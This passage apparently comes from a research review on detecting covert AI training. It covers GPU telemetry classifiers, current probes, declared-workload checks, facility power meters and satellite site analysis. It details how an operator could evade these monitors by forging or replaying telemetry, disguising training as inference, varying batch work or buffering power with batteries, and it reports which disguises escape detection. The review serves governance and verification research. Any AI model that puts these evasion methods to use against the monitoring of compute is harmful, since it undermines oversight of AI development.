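The paper's five rounds are too few to show whether resistance to white-box attacks builds up with more rounds, or whether an operator who has the classifier can always evade detection, and how much doing so would slow the training. The disguises were also fairly simple to program. They all used PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI, whereas a large developer or a state could rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chip.

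### Forged telemetry

All of these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. An operator could record the counter readings from an hour of real inference and replay them to the monitor while the chip trains. The classifier would correctly label the replayed readings as inference, and training would not slow down because the workload itself is unchanged. Retraining the classifier would not help, because the readings it receives contain no trace of the training.

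Whether the readings can be trusted depends on who controls the machine. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host computer, so the provider can read the counters and trust them. A company or state that owns its chips controls all the software on them. Against such an operator, Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects the readings at the source, sends them to the monitor with signatures that prevent replay, and proves that nobody has altered the monitoring program. They assumed these protections, which would be hardware-enabled mechanisms, and did not build them.

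Monfared and colleagues try to monitor chips without trusted counters. Their monitor sends the chip a new computing puzzle at random times and measures how long the answer takes, since a chip busy with other work should answer late. The puzzles use power and chip time. The researchers present the delays as a rough indication of use and do not claim they are proof against a determined operator.

A small experiment by Rahman and Tajdari shows that measuring power outside the chip can reveal activity that the GPU's telemetry misses. They ran 49 of their workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a power meter. Several disguises kept the computer's CPU very busy, and with these the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more from the wall than the GPU's telemetry showed. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific workloads.

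### A probe that the monitor owns

Gargiulo and Kulp used a measuring device that the monitor controls. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a flexible coil that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, to the power supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. The reading is a side channel, a physical trace of computing that the operator's software cannot rewrite. Without touching the probe, the operator can change the reading only by changing what the chip does.

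The dataset contained 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models left out of its training data. Slowing the sampling to about 38,000 samples a second only reduced accuracy to 95 percent, because almost all of the useful signal lies at low frequencies. In negotiations, operators may accept a slower probe more readily, since attackers have used similar measurements to reconstruct a model's design and weights.

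They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which gave another 680 recordings. They also measured how much each disguise slowed the training of four of the models. The detection ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals. "Hardened" means the detector had trained on the other three disguises but not the one being tested.

| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Original detector | Hardened detector |
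|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates split up | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttled training | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The losses are measured values of C, the cost of hiding in the hiding condition. A 28 percent loss lengthens a 100-day training run to about 139 days, and a 69 percent loss lengthens it to about 326 days. An operator that makes up for the loss with more chips needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as much computing power. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for frontier models, that is equivalent to falling two and a half to ten months behind.

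Ten months may be too long for a company racing its competitors. The LessWrong post notes that the expense and delay will not stop an operator with other motives. When the disguise consists of inference, the measured loss can overstate how much computing is wasted, because an operator with real users has to run inference anyway. Its training still takes just as long.

The added rule raised detection of the LoRA disguise from 48–88 percent to at least 98 percent. The random forest had missed some disguised recordings because it averaged over the whole five seconds, and the weight update took up only about 1 percent of that time. The rule checks for the single deep dip in current that an update causes and relabels the recording as training if it finds one. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it relabelled none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, but it did add false alarms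 on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing which disguise it had to catch, and they did not then let the operator adapt to it. The 98 percent is therefore a detection rate against an operator that has not read the paper. The dip may be hard to remove, since training has to update the weights somehow, but nobody has yet measured what an informed operator would have to give up to make it less visible. They present the four disguises as a first look and published all the recordings so that others can develop stronger disguises.

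Unlike telemetry, the probe requires physical access to the operator's hardware. Somebody has to attach it, protect it from tampering and probably stay on site to watch it. A domestic regulator could require a company to allow this, and a treaty could provide for it, but an intelligence service working from abroad cannot use the method.

### Checking a chip against a declaration

Both detectors described so far learned from examples of forbidden work, so they are weakest against disguises that nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests an approach that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which the monitor records only the work the operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything else. Hidden training then has to look like one particular kind of permitted work, which is harder than not looking like training.

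This test again used a current probe on one H200, this time recording 23.4 hours in long stretches. The declared work was idling and the two stages of inference (reading a prompt and generating an answer). Kimpson disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it beside inference on the same chip, varying its timing, padding it, and limiting its power. The check had not been trained on any of these disguises, but it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training.

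Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor for a day that included 188 complete training episodes concealed by inference, some as short as five seconds. It caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But almost all of that time was idle, and the half hour or so of inference is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour.

These numbers look better than those of the other two studies, but the test was easier in two respects. Kimpson did not include LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that had defeated the earlier detectors most often, and did not test an operator that tunes its disguise to the check. Such an operator would need to lower its score only slightly. The closest disguised run scored at least 0.658 against an alarm threshold of 0.629, and a few windows of declared inference scored higher than that. An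 informed operator could make the same recordings on its own chips and adjust its disguise until its score fell below the threshold.

The reference recordings are the other weak point. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms over permitted work, from silent ones, in which it misses training and raises no alarms. When the recordings left out idling altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, which no inspector could overlook. The silent failures arose in two ways:

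- The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When idling appeared only in the second set, the threshold rose to accommodate it, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without a single false alarm.
- The operator may secretly train while the monitor makes its recordings. A small share of training in the threshold set was enough to hide the most difficult disguise completely.

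Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings. They can also test the monitor by running some training themselves and checking whether it raises an alarm. This test exposed the first kind of silent failure at once, since the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of undisguised training. It did not expose the second kind, in which the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training but missed the disguised run, so the inspectors' test has to use training disguised in the way they are worried about.

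An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. The check raised an alarm for nearly all of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may turn out to have an innocent explanation. How often alarms have innocent explanations will depend on how varied the declared work is. Kimpson declared the work of one small model, while a commercial provider may serve many models under changing loads and would have to declare and record all of that work. Recordings from a single day also worked poorly for other days. In a rough test, a check that relied on them flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on those days.

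*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* applies the same idea in the opposite direction. It fits a check only to the power readings of language models in training, so that an operator could show that a declared training run is genuine. A check fitted to Meta's Llama models also accepted the training of Alibaba's Qwen models, while inference looked clearly different.

Kimpson's recordings also provide an outside test of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors, in which the hardened detector raised far more false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt both detectors from their published data. The original one missed the most difficult disguised run but flagged only 2.4 percent of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts as training. The hardened one caught the disguised run but also flagged all the prompt-reading windows. Kimpson's equipment differed and the rebuilt detector was less accurate on the original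 data (91 percent instead of 97), so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, a monitor should check its false alarms on permitted work each time it adds disguises to its training data.

### From one chip to a cluster

None of these experiments used more than eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands or more. The models were also small. Kimpson's had 168 million weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp's had 4 to 21 billion. The largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion, and they note that today's frontier models are often much larger.

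Monitoring a whole cluster may detect training little better than monitoring a single chip, because an operator will probably use the same disguise on every chip, and a disguise that works on one is likely to work on the others. False alarms, however, increase with the number of chips. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, a detector watching 100,000 chips that run only inference would flag about 3,000 of them at any moment, unless the monitor combined their readings before deciding whether they were training.

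Traffic between chips that train one model together gives the monitor evidence that a single chip cannot. Rahman and Tajdari tested four disguises spread over several chips in one machine, and their classifier flagged at least 99.6 percent of the runs, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. They expect traffic between machines to be just as revealing, but they did not test it, and links between machines work differently from those inside one. Chips that work in step also raise and lower their power use together, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for training in the electricity use of a whole facility.

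Single-chip tests also assume that the monitor knows where the chips are. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* (2026) of recent workshop papers describes another of his papers. For that paper, he simulated training spread over many small groups of chips connected through the internet, and found that hardware costing under $4 billion could exceed 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold in current regulation. Each group would be too small to trigger monitoring requirements, so its chips would carry neither a probe nor protected telemetry.

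## What a facility power meter can establish

A monitor that cannot attach a probe to every chip can clamp a meter around the cable that feeds a rack, a row of racks or a whole building. As with the probe, the operator's software cannot forge the readings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much computing such a meter can show has taken place. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also by Kimpson and colleagues, examines whether it can show that a large training run is under way. Both papers assume the operator knows how the monitor reads the meter.

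### Why energy per operation varies

Rules on AI often apply above a certain number of operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Every operation uses energy, so a monitor could in principle measure the energy, subtract overhead such as idle power and cooling, and divide the rest by the energy per operation. In symbols, the power at any moment is

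P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each one uses, and P₀ the overhead. The trouble is that r depends on how the operator runs the work.

Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, by running the same matrix multiplication in 60 variants. The number format mattered most. Multiplying 32-bit numbers took about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as multiplying 8-bit integers. The values being multiplied changed the energy by a factor of almost two, because transistors use energy when they switch and zeros make few of them switch. Fetching data from more distant memory added only 4 percent, though it would add more in work that moves a lot of data. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the supply voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed. The researchers didn't have permission to set the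 clock speed, so they estimated this factor at about 1.5 from the literature.

Energy use per operation varied 25-fold across the variants, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The operator controls all of the factors behind this range, and the meter registers none of them. The same reading could therefore come from a small number of energy-intensive operations or a large number of efficient ones.

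### The bound on hidden work

Suppose the operator declares some work, and the monitor confirms by other means, such as recomputing it, that the work ran and used the declared number format. The monitor then raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could have needed. An operator that runs the declared work with less energy than this limit can use the difference for hidden work without raising an alarm.

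The most hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the same period, is

β(h) = the smaller of h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + b and (1 − h)γ.

The symbols are:

- h, the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared number format;
- r_hi and r_lo, the most and the least energy that an operation of the declared work may use;
- r_cov, the least energy that a hidden operation may use;
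- b, the hidden work that fits into the monitor's uncertainty about overhead;
- γ, the chip's peak speed in the number format of the hidden work, divided by its peak speed in the declared format.

The expression with b is an energy limit. More declared work gives the operator more energy to save, and those savings can cover more hidden work. The expression with γ is a time limit, because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

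In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers and takes 0.51 picojoules per operation. The A100 processes 8-bit integers up to twice as fast, so γ is 2. The overhead lies within a band 41.2 watts wide. Dividing that width by 0.51 picojoules and by the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations a second gives b ≈ 0.26. The energy limit is then about 2.14h + 0.26.

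If the declared work fills a tenth of the chip's capacity, the energy limit allows hidden work worth 0.47 of capacity. If it fills nine tenths, there is energy to spare, but the remaining time allows only 0.2. Hidden work peaks at 1.16 of capacity, where the declared share h is 0.42 and the two limits are equal. This peak can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and hidden work can use faster ones. The operator decides how much work to declare, so the monitor can only rule out hidden work above 1.16.

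A hundred thousand A100s could perform at most about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the worst case applied to every chip, about 3 × 10²⁶ operations could be hidden from the meter, three times as many as a frontier training run uses.

That is too pessimistic for hidden training. The 0.51 picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful, and Kimpson and colleagues do not consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, the formula's worst case falls to 0.66. The researchers also ran layers of a real language model in 8-bit form on real text and measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Replacing 0.51 with 2.53 in the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives about 0.40.

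The formula also assumes the operator can reach the best value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To test how much of the bound an operator can use, the researchers built pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work and almost the same total energy. One run was honest, and the other did the declared work with less energy and used the rest for hidden operations. Hidden work of up to 0.41 of capacity passed the meter's check, at a level of declared work where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. But these hidden operations used only 0.54 picojoules each, about a fifth of the energy per operation in the real model layers, so the experiment does not show that 0.41 of capacity is available for useful work.

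### What further access buys

More information about the chip tightens the bound. The table lists the steps Kimpson and colleagues used to lower it to 0.059, with each step added to those above it.

| What the monitor knows or assumes | How it comes to know this | Most hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | Separate check | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs | Rerunning it, with the clock speed known | 0.34 |
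| Hidden operations cost at least as much as the measured model layers | Assumption | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | Assumption | 0.059 |

Rerunning helps because the monitor processes the same data on its own chips and measures the energy used. This narrows the gap between r_hi and r_lo from 1.09 picojoules to the difference between the monitor's chips and the operator's, which the researchers assume is 0.05 picojoules. Three other A100s measured within 2 or 3 percent of the first, but the researchers did not test other chip models. If the two sides' chips differed by 0.2 picojoules, as chips from different makers might, the bound would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

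The monitor also has to know what clock speed the operator ran the work at. Otherwise the voltage is unknown, which brings back most of the uncertainty, and the bound stays near 1 even after a rerun. The chip could report its clock speed in a signed statement, the facility could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but none of these methods is ready for use.

Access alone therefore brings the bound to 0.34. Lowering it further to 0.059 requires assumptions about what the operator would hide, which the operator can violate by finding useful work that draws less power. Even at 0.059, the operator could hide up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations on the hundred thousand A100s in 100 days, about a sixth of a frontier run.

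These numbers are for single chips of one model, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter, which the researchers trusted for a laboratory test. A meter on a cable also measures the power used for cooling and lost in conversion, which makes the overhead less certain and b larger. Nobody has yet worked out the formula for a facility, where the operator can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

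Publishing the method does not weaken the bound, because it already assumes the operator uses the best strategy the formula can describe. The bound is loose, though, and uses only the total energy. If the operator can freely vary the energy per operation from moment to moment, changes in power draw over time add no information about the total number of operations, but they can show what kind of work is running.

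### The rhythm of synchronous training

Chips that train one model together all compute at once, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This cycle, called an iteration, repeats throughout the run. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) gives a rate of roughly one iteration a second, with a range of 0.5 to 1.5. In that paper, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent for the rest. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an H100's power drops by 80 percent within milliseconds.

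Electrical engineers study these swings because they can disturb the grid. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports swings of up to hundreds of megawatts and reproduces a power curve from racks of H100s in which the two phases visibly alternate.

The rhythm is easier to see with more chips. Swings that occur in step grow in proportion to the number of chips, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. With 10,000 chips, the common rhythm is 10,000 times as large as on one chip, but the unrelated fluctuations are only 100 times as large. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues found a rhythm of a few watts in a total of about 370 watts.

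Inference power draw varies faster and less regularly. A server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so its workload keeps changing and its power fluctuates over a broad range of frequencies.

### Following the rhythm as it drifts

A test that looks for one fixed frequency would miss many real runs, because the frequency drifts. Each iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheated GPU or congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to track a faint signal whose frequency drifts.

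The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it calculates how strong the fluctuations are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, relative to the typical strength in that frame. The result resembles a map with time along one axis and frequency along the other, on which a training run appears as a bright, wavering line. The tracker looks for the path across the map with the highest score,

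V = (1/N) × max [Σ L(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ the number of the frequency that the path occupies in frame j, and L the logarithm of the relative strength there. The subtracted sum charges one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency. A path can therefore bend to follow a bright line, but jumping around to collect random bright spots costs more than it gains. A standard procedure called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying all of them.

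The monitor compares V with a threshold, about 0.91 for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In one example, pure inference scored 0.73.

The researchers tested the tracker on simulated facilities in which 90 percent of the peak AI load was either one large training run or inference, and small training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest. When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker caught 96 to 100 percent of the large training runs in five minutes, depending on how far the rhythm drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent at moderate drift.

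A slow meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection falls to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second has about the same effect, because the high and low phases of one iteration then cancel. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling, as many do, needs about 3.4 readings a second. This is millions of times slower than the sampling rate of the probe Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip. Hourly electricity records are too coarse to show these phases.

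### Eight classes of hiding

In the simulations, the operator knows the tracker, its threshold and the meter's specification, and controls everything behind the meter. The only thing it cannot know is the meter's random noise. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight classes of hiding at various strengths, one class at a time. For each class, the table gives the tracker's lowest detection rate over five minutes, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

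| Class of hiding | Lowest detection rate | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pauses between iterations | 76% | 159% more time |
| Slow changes in the rhythm | 97% | 356% more time in one test |
| Varying the work per iteration | 27% | No loss of speed, but 93–267% more computing |
| Irregular shifts in when iterations begin | 100% | Not measured |
| Moving the rhythm within the monitored range | 100% | Not measured |
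| Smoother transitions between phases | 100% | Not measured |
| Extra load in the low-power phase | 100% | Measured only together with pauses |
| Mixing the run with other work | 100% | Not measured |

Varying the work was the only method that defeated the tracker more than half the time. The chips stay busy, so the operator processes as much text per day as before, but the model learns less from it. A training step averages the corrections suggested by a batch of text, and adding more text to the batch helps less and less. In a standard model of this effect, a step on a batch of size B makes B/(B + N) of the progress of a perfect step, where N measures how much the corrections vary from one piece of text to the next. A batch of size N gives half the progress, and a batch ten times as large gives 91 percent. An operator that varies the work spends much of its text on inefficient steps like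 the larger one.

To measure the loss, the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights. To reach the same result as undisguised training, one form of the disguise needed 267 percent more computing and the other needed 93 percent more. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for frontier models, the first form would cause a delay of ten to eleven months and the second a delay of five to six months.

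The upper figure matters little against an informed operator, because the form of hiding with the lower penalty, 93 percent, also works better. It escaped detection in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, compared with 55 percent for the other form. Its penalty fell to 81 percent when the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the honest operator and the hiding one. They tried few alternatives, and a determined operator might find a schedule with a still lower penalty.

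### From five minutes to a day

A monitor can combine evidence from many five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues compare the tracker's score in each period with the scores of 5,000 simulated periods without a large training run. If a share p of the simulated periods scored at least as high, the monitor multiplies its evidence by 1/(2√p). A score in the top 1 percent multiplies the evidence by at least 5, and a middling score multiplies it by about 0.7. The monitor raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five consecutive scores in the top 1 percent would be enough to trigger it.

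For a compliant facility, the product tends to shrink. If the periods are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent, however long the monitor watches. In the simulation, three of 2,000 compliant facilities set off an alarm within a day, which is consistent with that limit, allowing for chance variation. If real sites behaved like the simulated ones, a monitor with 200 compliant sites would expect no more than 0.2 false alarms in total.

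The test caught every run that used the more expensive form of varied work within six hours. Of the runs that used the cheaper form, it caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. For nearly all of the 13 percent it missed, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching longer with the same test would not have helped.

Whether a run escaped detection depended mostly on the speed of its rhythm, which the simulation drew at random, so the 87 percent is an average over rhythms. An informed operator can run the tracker on its own simulations to learn which rhythms escape. It cannot choose a rhythm freely, because the rhythm follows from the size of the model, the batch and the hardware, but it does not have to accept a random one. The study did not test this kind of combination. The averages in the single-chip experiments had the same weakness.

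The monitor can also improve detection. A version of the tracker that adds up all possible paths, instead of following only the best one, raised five-minute detection of the cheaper form from 28 to 36 percent.

### Simulated facilities and look-alike loads

Every detection rate for the tracker comes from simulated power curves. The training part of the simulation follows Ko and Zhu, who took their numbers from published studies because measurements from the largest new sites are not public. Their 30 percent drop in power is much smaller than the 80 percent that *EasyRider* gives for one H100, so the real rhythm may be stronger than the simulated one. The inference part has weaker support because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how AI servers schedule requests and have not compared it with measured curves. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the threshold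 is too low and false alarms will be more common. Suitable public data may take a while, since *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open collection of GPU power recordings, still lists training across several machines and facility-level measurements as future work.

The overhead of using varied work to disguise a frontier run is unknown for a different reason. The network tested was tiny, at 30 million weights, and the batch-size model predicts that the overhead depends heavily on N. For the form with the higher overhead, it predicts 184 percent when N equals the normal batch size but only 53 percent when N is sixteen times as large. The model is only a rough guide, since it predicted 163 percent for a case in which the researchers measured 267 percent.

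Some permitted work draws power in the same rhythm as training. Three more elaborate detectors classified each of five loads that train nothing as training at least 97 percent of the time. These loads included a repeating non-AI program, inference requests that arrive in regular waves, and the switching of a power controller. The detectors did the same with a program that goes through every step of training and then discards the result, which also set off Kimpson's single-chip check. Better analysis of the readings cannot solve this, because any detector will classify two loads with identical power curves the same way.

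An alarm means that something at the site runs on a schedule like that of training, but the source could be other equipment. Gravitational-wave astronomers have a similar problem with their own equipment and discard any signal that coincides with a known source of interference. A monitor could list the known sources at each site and ignore alarms that match them, but an operator that knew the list could shift its training rhythm to a listed frequency. Keeping the list secret would help little, since the operator can measure its own equipment.

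### Energy storage and where to put the meter

The most serious way around the tracker, which is outside the eight classes, is to put a battery or another energy store between the chips and the meter. The store can supply power while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate. If it is large enough, the meter registers a flat load instead of the rhythm, and training still runs at full speed. The operator has to buy and maintain the equipment and loses some energy in each cycle, but nobody has compared these costs with the 93 percent for varied work.

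Operators also have an innocent reason to install energy storage, because grid companies want smoother loads. The *EasyRider* prototype builds storage into the rack and spreads a sudden 80 percent drop in the rack's power over tens of seconds. Smoothing that slow would remove nearly all of a power fluctuation that repeats every second. If such racks become common, a smooth power curve will not be suspicious.

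Partial smoothing interferes less with detection. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) notes that if the smoothing acts as a fixed linear filter, the load keeps its original rhythm, so the tracker still has a signal to detect. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, removing half of the swing around the training rhythm lowered detection by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90 to 100 percent at the least favourable frequencies lowered it to between 45 and 63 percent. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one common type of grid battery offsets only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations. The tracker would probably still work with such batteries in place, but an operator that wants to hide its training can buy more storage than the grid requires.

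Kimpson and colleagues reply that the monitor can move the meter, or add a second one, between the energy store and the chips, where the load still swings. The monitor could also meter the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training to flatten the load. Either meter stays well away from the chips if the store serves a whole building or a row of racks, but if each rack has its own storage, the meter has to go inside the rack. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 72 to a rack would then need about 1,400 meters, or meters on a random sample of racks. Inspectors would also need access to every rack, so the method would lose much of the appeal of a facility meter.

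### Why the rhythm lasts better than the total

The two papers treat the operator's knowledge differently. The bound on hidden work applies to every operator that fits the formula's assumptions, including ones nobody has anticipated, while the tracker's detection rates apply only to the disguises the researchers tried. A fair comparison would need the tracker's worst-case detection rate, which is unknown and could be much lower than 87 percent.

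The evidence so far suggests that the rhythm of power use is still a more durable signal than total energy once the method is public. An operator can change how much energy an operation uses without slowing down, and the monitor can't detect this without data from inside the chip. To change the rhythm, the operator must either interfere with the training itself, which slows it or reduces what the model learns, or install equipment that an inspector can find. In the hiding condition, C is therefore low for the total and substantial for the rhythm, at least in small experiments.

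However, the rhythm does not show how large a run is. If a site is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, the tracker will detect those runs too, and telling a permitted run from a forbidden one requires knowing the run's size, which the meter measures poorly. A facility meter is therefore most useful at sites where the operator has declared that it does no training or must announce each run in advance. An alarm at such a site is a reason to send inspectors or ask for records.

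## Satellite images, cooling equipment and electricity use

A monitor cannot use a meter on the supply cable at a site that it doesn't know about or cannot enter. The monitor has to work from outside instead, using the building's appearance, its waste heat and any records the operator has filed with local authorities and electricity companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts compile the most detailed public example of such work, a catalogue of large AI data centres.

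### Counting fans to estimate chips

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Its cooling equipment stands outside or on the roof, usually as rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count fans, analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

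The fans matter because they indicate how much heat the equipment can remove. Epoch AI worked out this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its analysts then use two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that computing equipment draws, including servers and network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Power supplies and lighting also give off heat, so the cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE.

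One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water circulation capacity stated in a permit converts to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard method, so the estimate from the image is within 1 percent of the permit figure.

With a cooling overhead of 1.1, halfway between 1 and Google's peak PUE, the building's IT power is 210.5 / 1.1, or about 191 megawatts, and its total power is about 230 megawatts. Google uses its own chips in Omaha, but for simplicity this calculation uses the 700 watts that an H100 draws. For servers from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, which gives about 1.22 kilowatts per chip. The building could hold about 157,000 chips at that power.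 With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, the range is 112,000 to 220,000.

The model's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, but this was a lenient test because Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those values. The error could be larger, because the same cooling unit may remove half or twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 megawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

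Even an exact power estimate leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because computing per watt depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the whole site's IT power will grow 1.7-fold, from 237 megawatts in September 2026 to 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold as newer chips do more with each watt. Images of the roof don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from estimates of which company owned which chips about three months earlier, so this part of the method depends on sales data.

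### Permits, electricity records and infrared

In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their generators, and the application gives their number and capacity. Operators often size backup power to match a site's peak load, though less reliably at the largest sites. Epoch AI compares these documents with images and company statements. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

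Using several sources protects the monitor against honest mistakes and makes deception harder, because an operator has to keep them all consistent. But the operator supplies the permit application, and a government that wants to hide a site can keep the application secret.

Electricity companies keep records that the operator does not write. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that analysts can search these records for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do not. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A steady load is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely at a site. The search also requires the electricity company's cooperation, and an operator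 that generates its own power will not appear in the records.

Infrared cameras can show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, but a state can close its airspace to drones. Satellites avoid that problem, but their images show less detail. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company SatVu says its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night, and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. At 3.5 metres, one of the Omaha fans would cover about two pixels, so an analyst might see that a row of towers is warm but could not count the fans.

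### Finding an unknown site

Measuring a site is much easier than finding it. Epoch AI learns of data centres mainly from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. For instance, it first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Analysts then searched images of Madison County, found newly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A monitor searching for a secret site may not know which county to search or what the buildings look like.

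Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The catalogue concentrates on the largest data centres, and many of their owners had publicised them, so the estimate is not a detection rate for hidden sites.

Size makes a great difference to the search. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's computing speed:

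| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest of these facilities needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the US, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. The smallest facility fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

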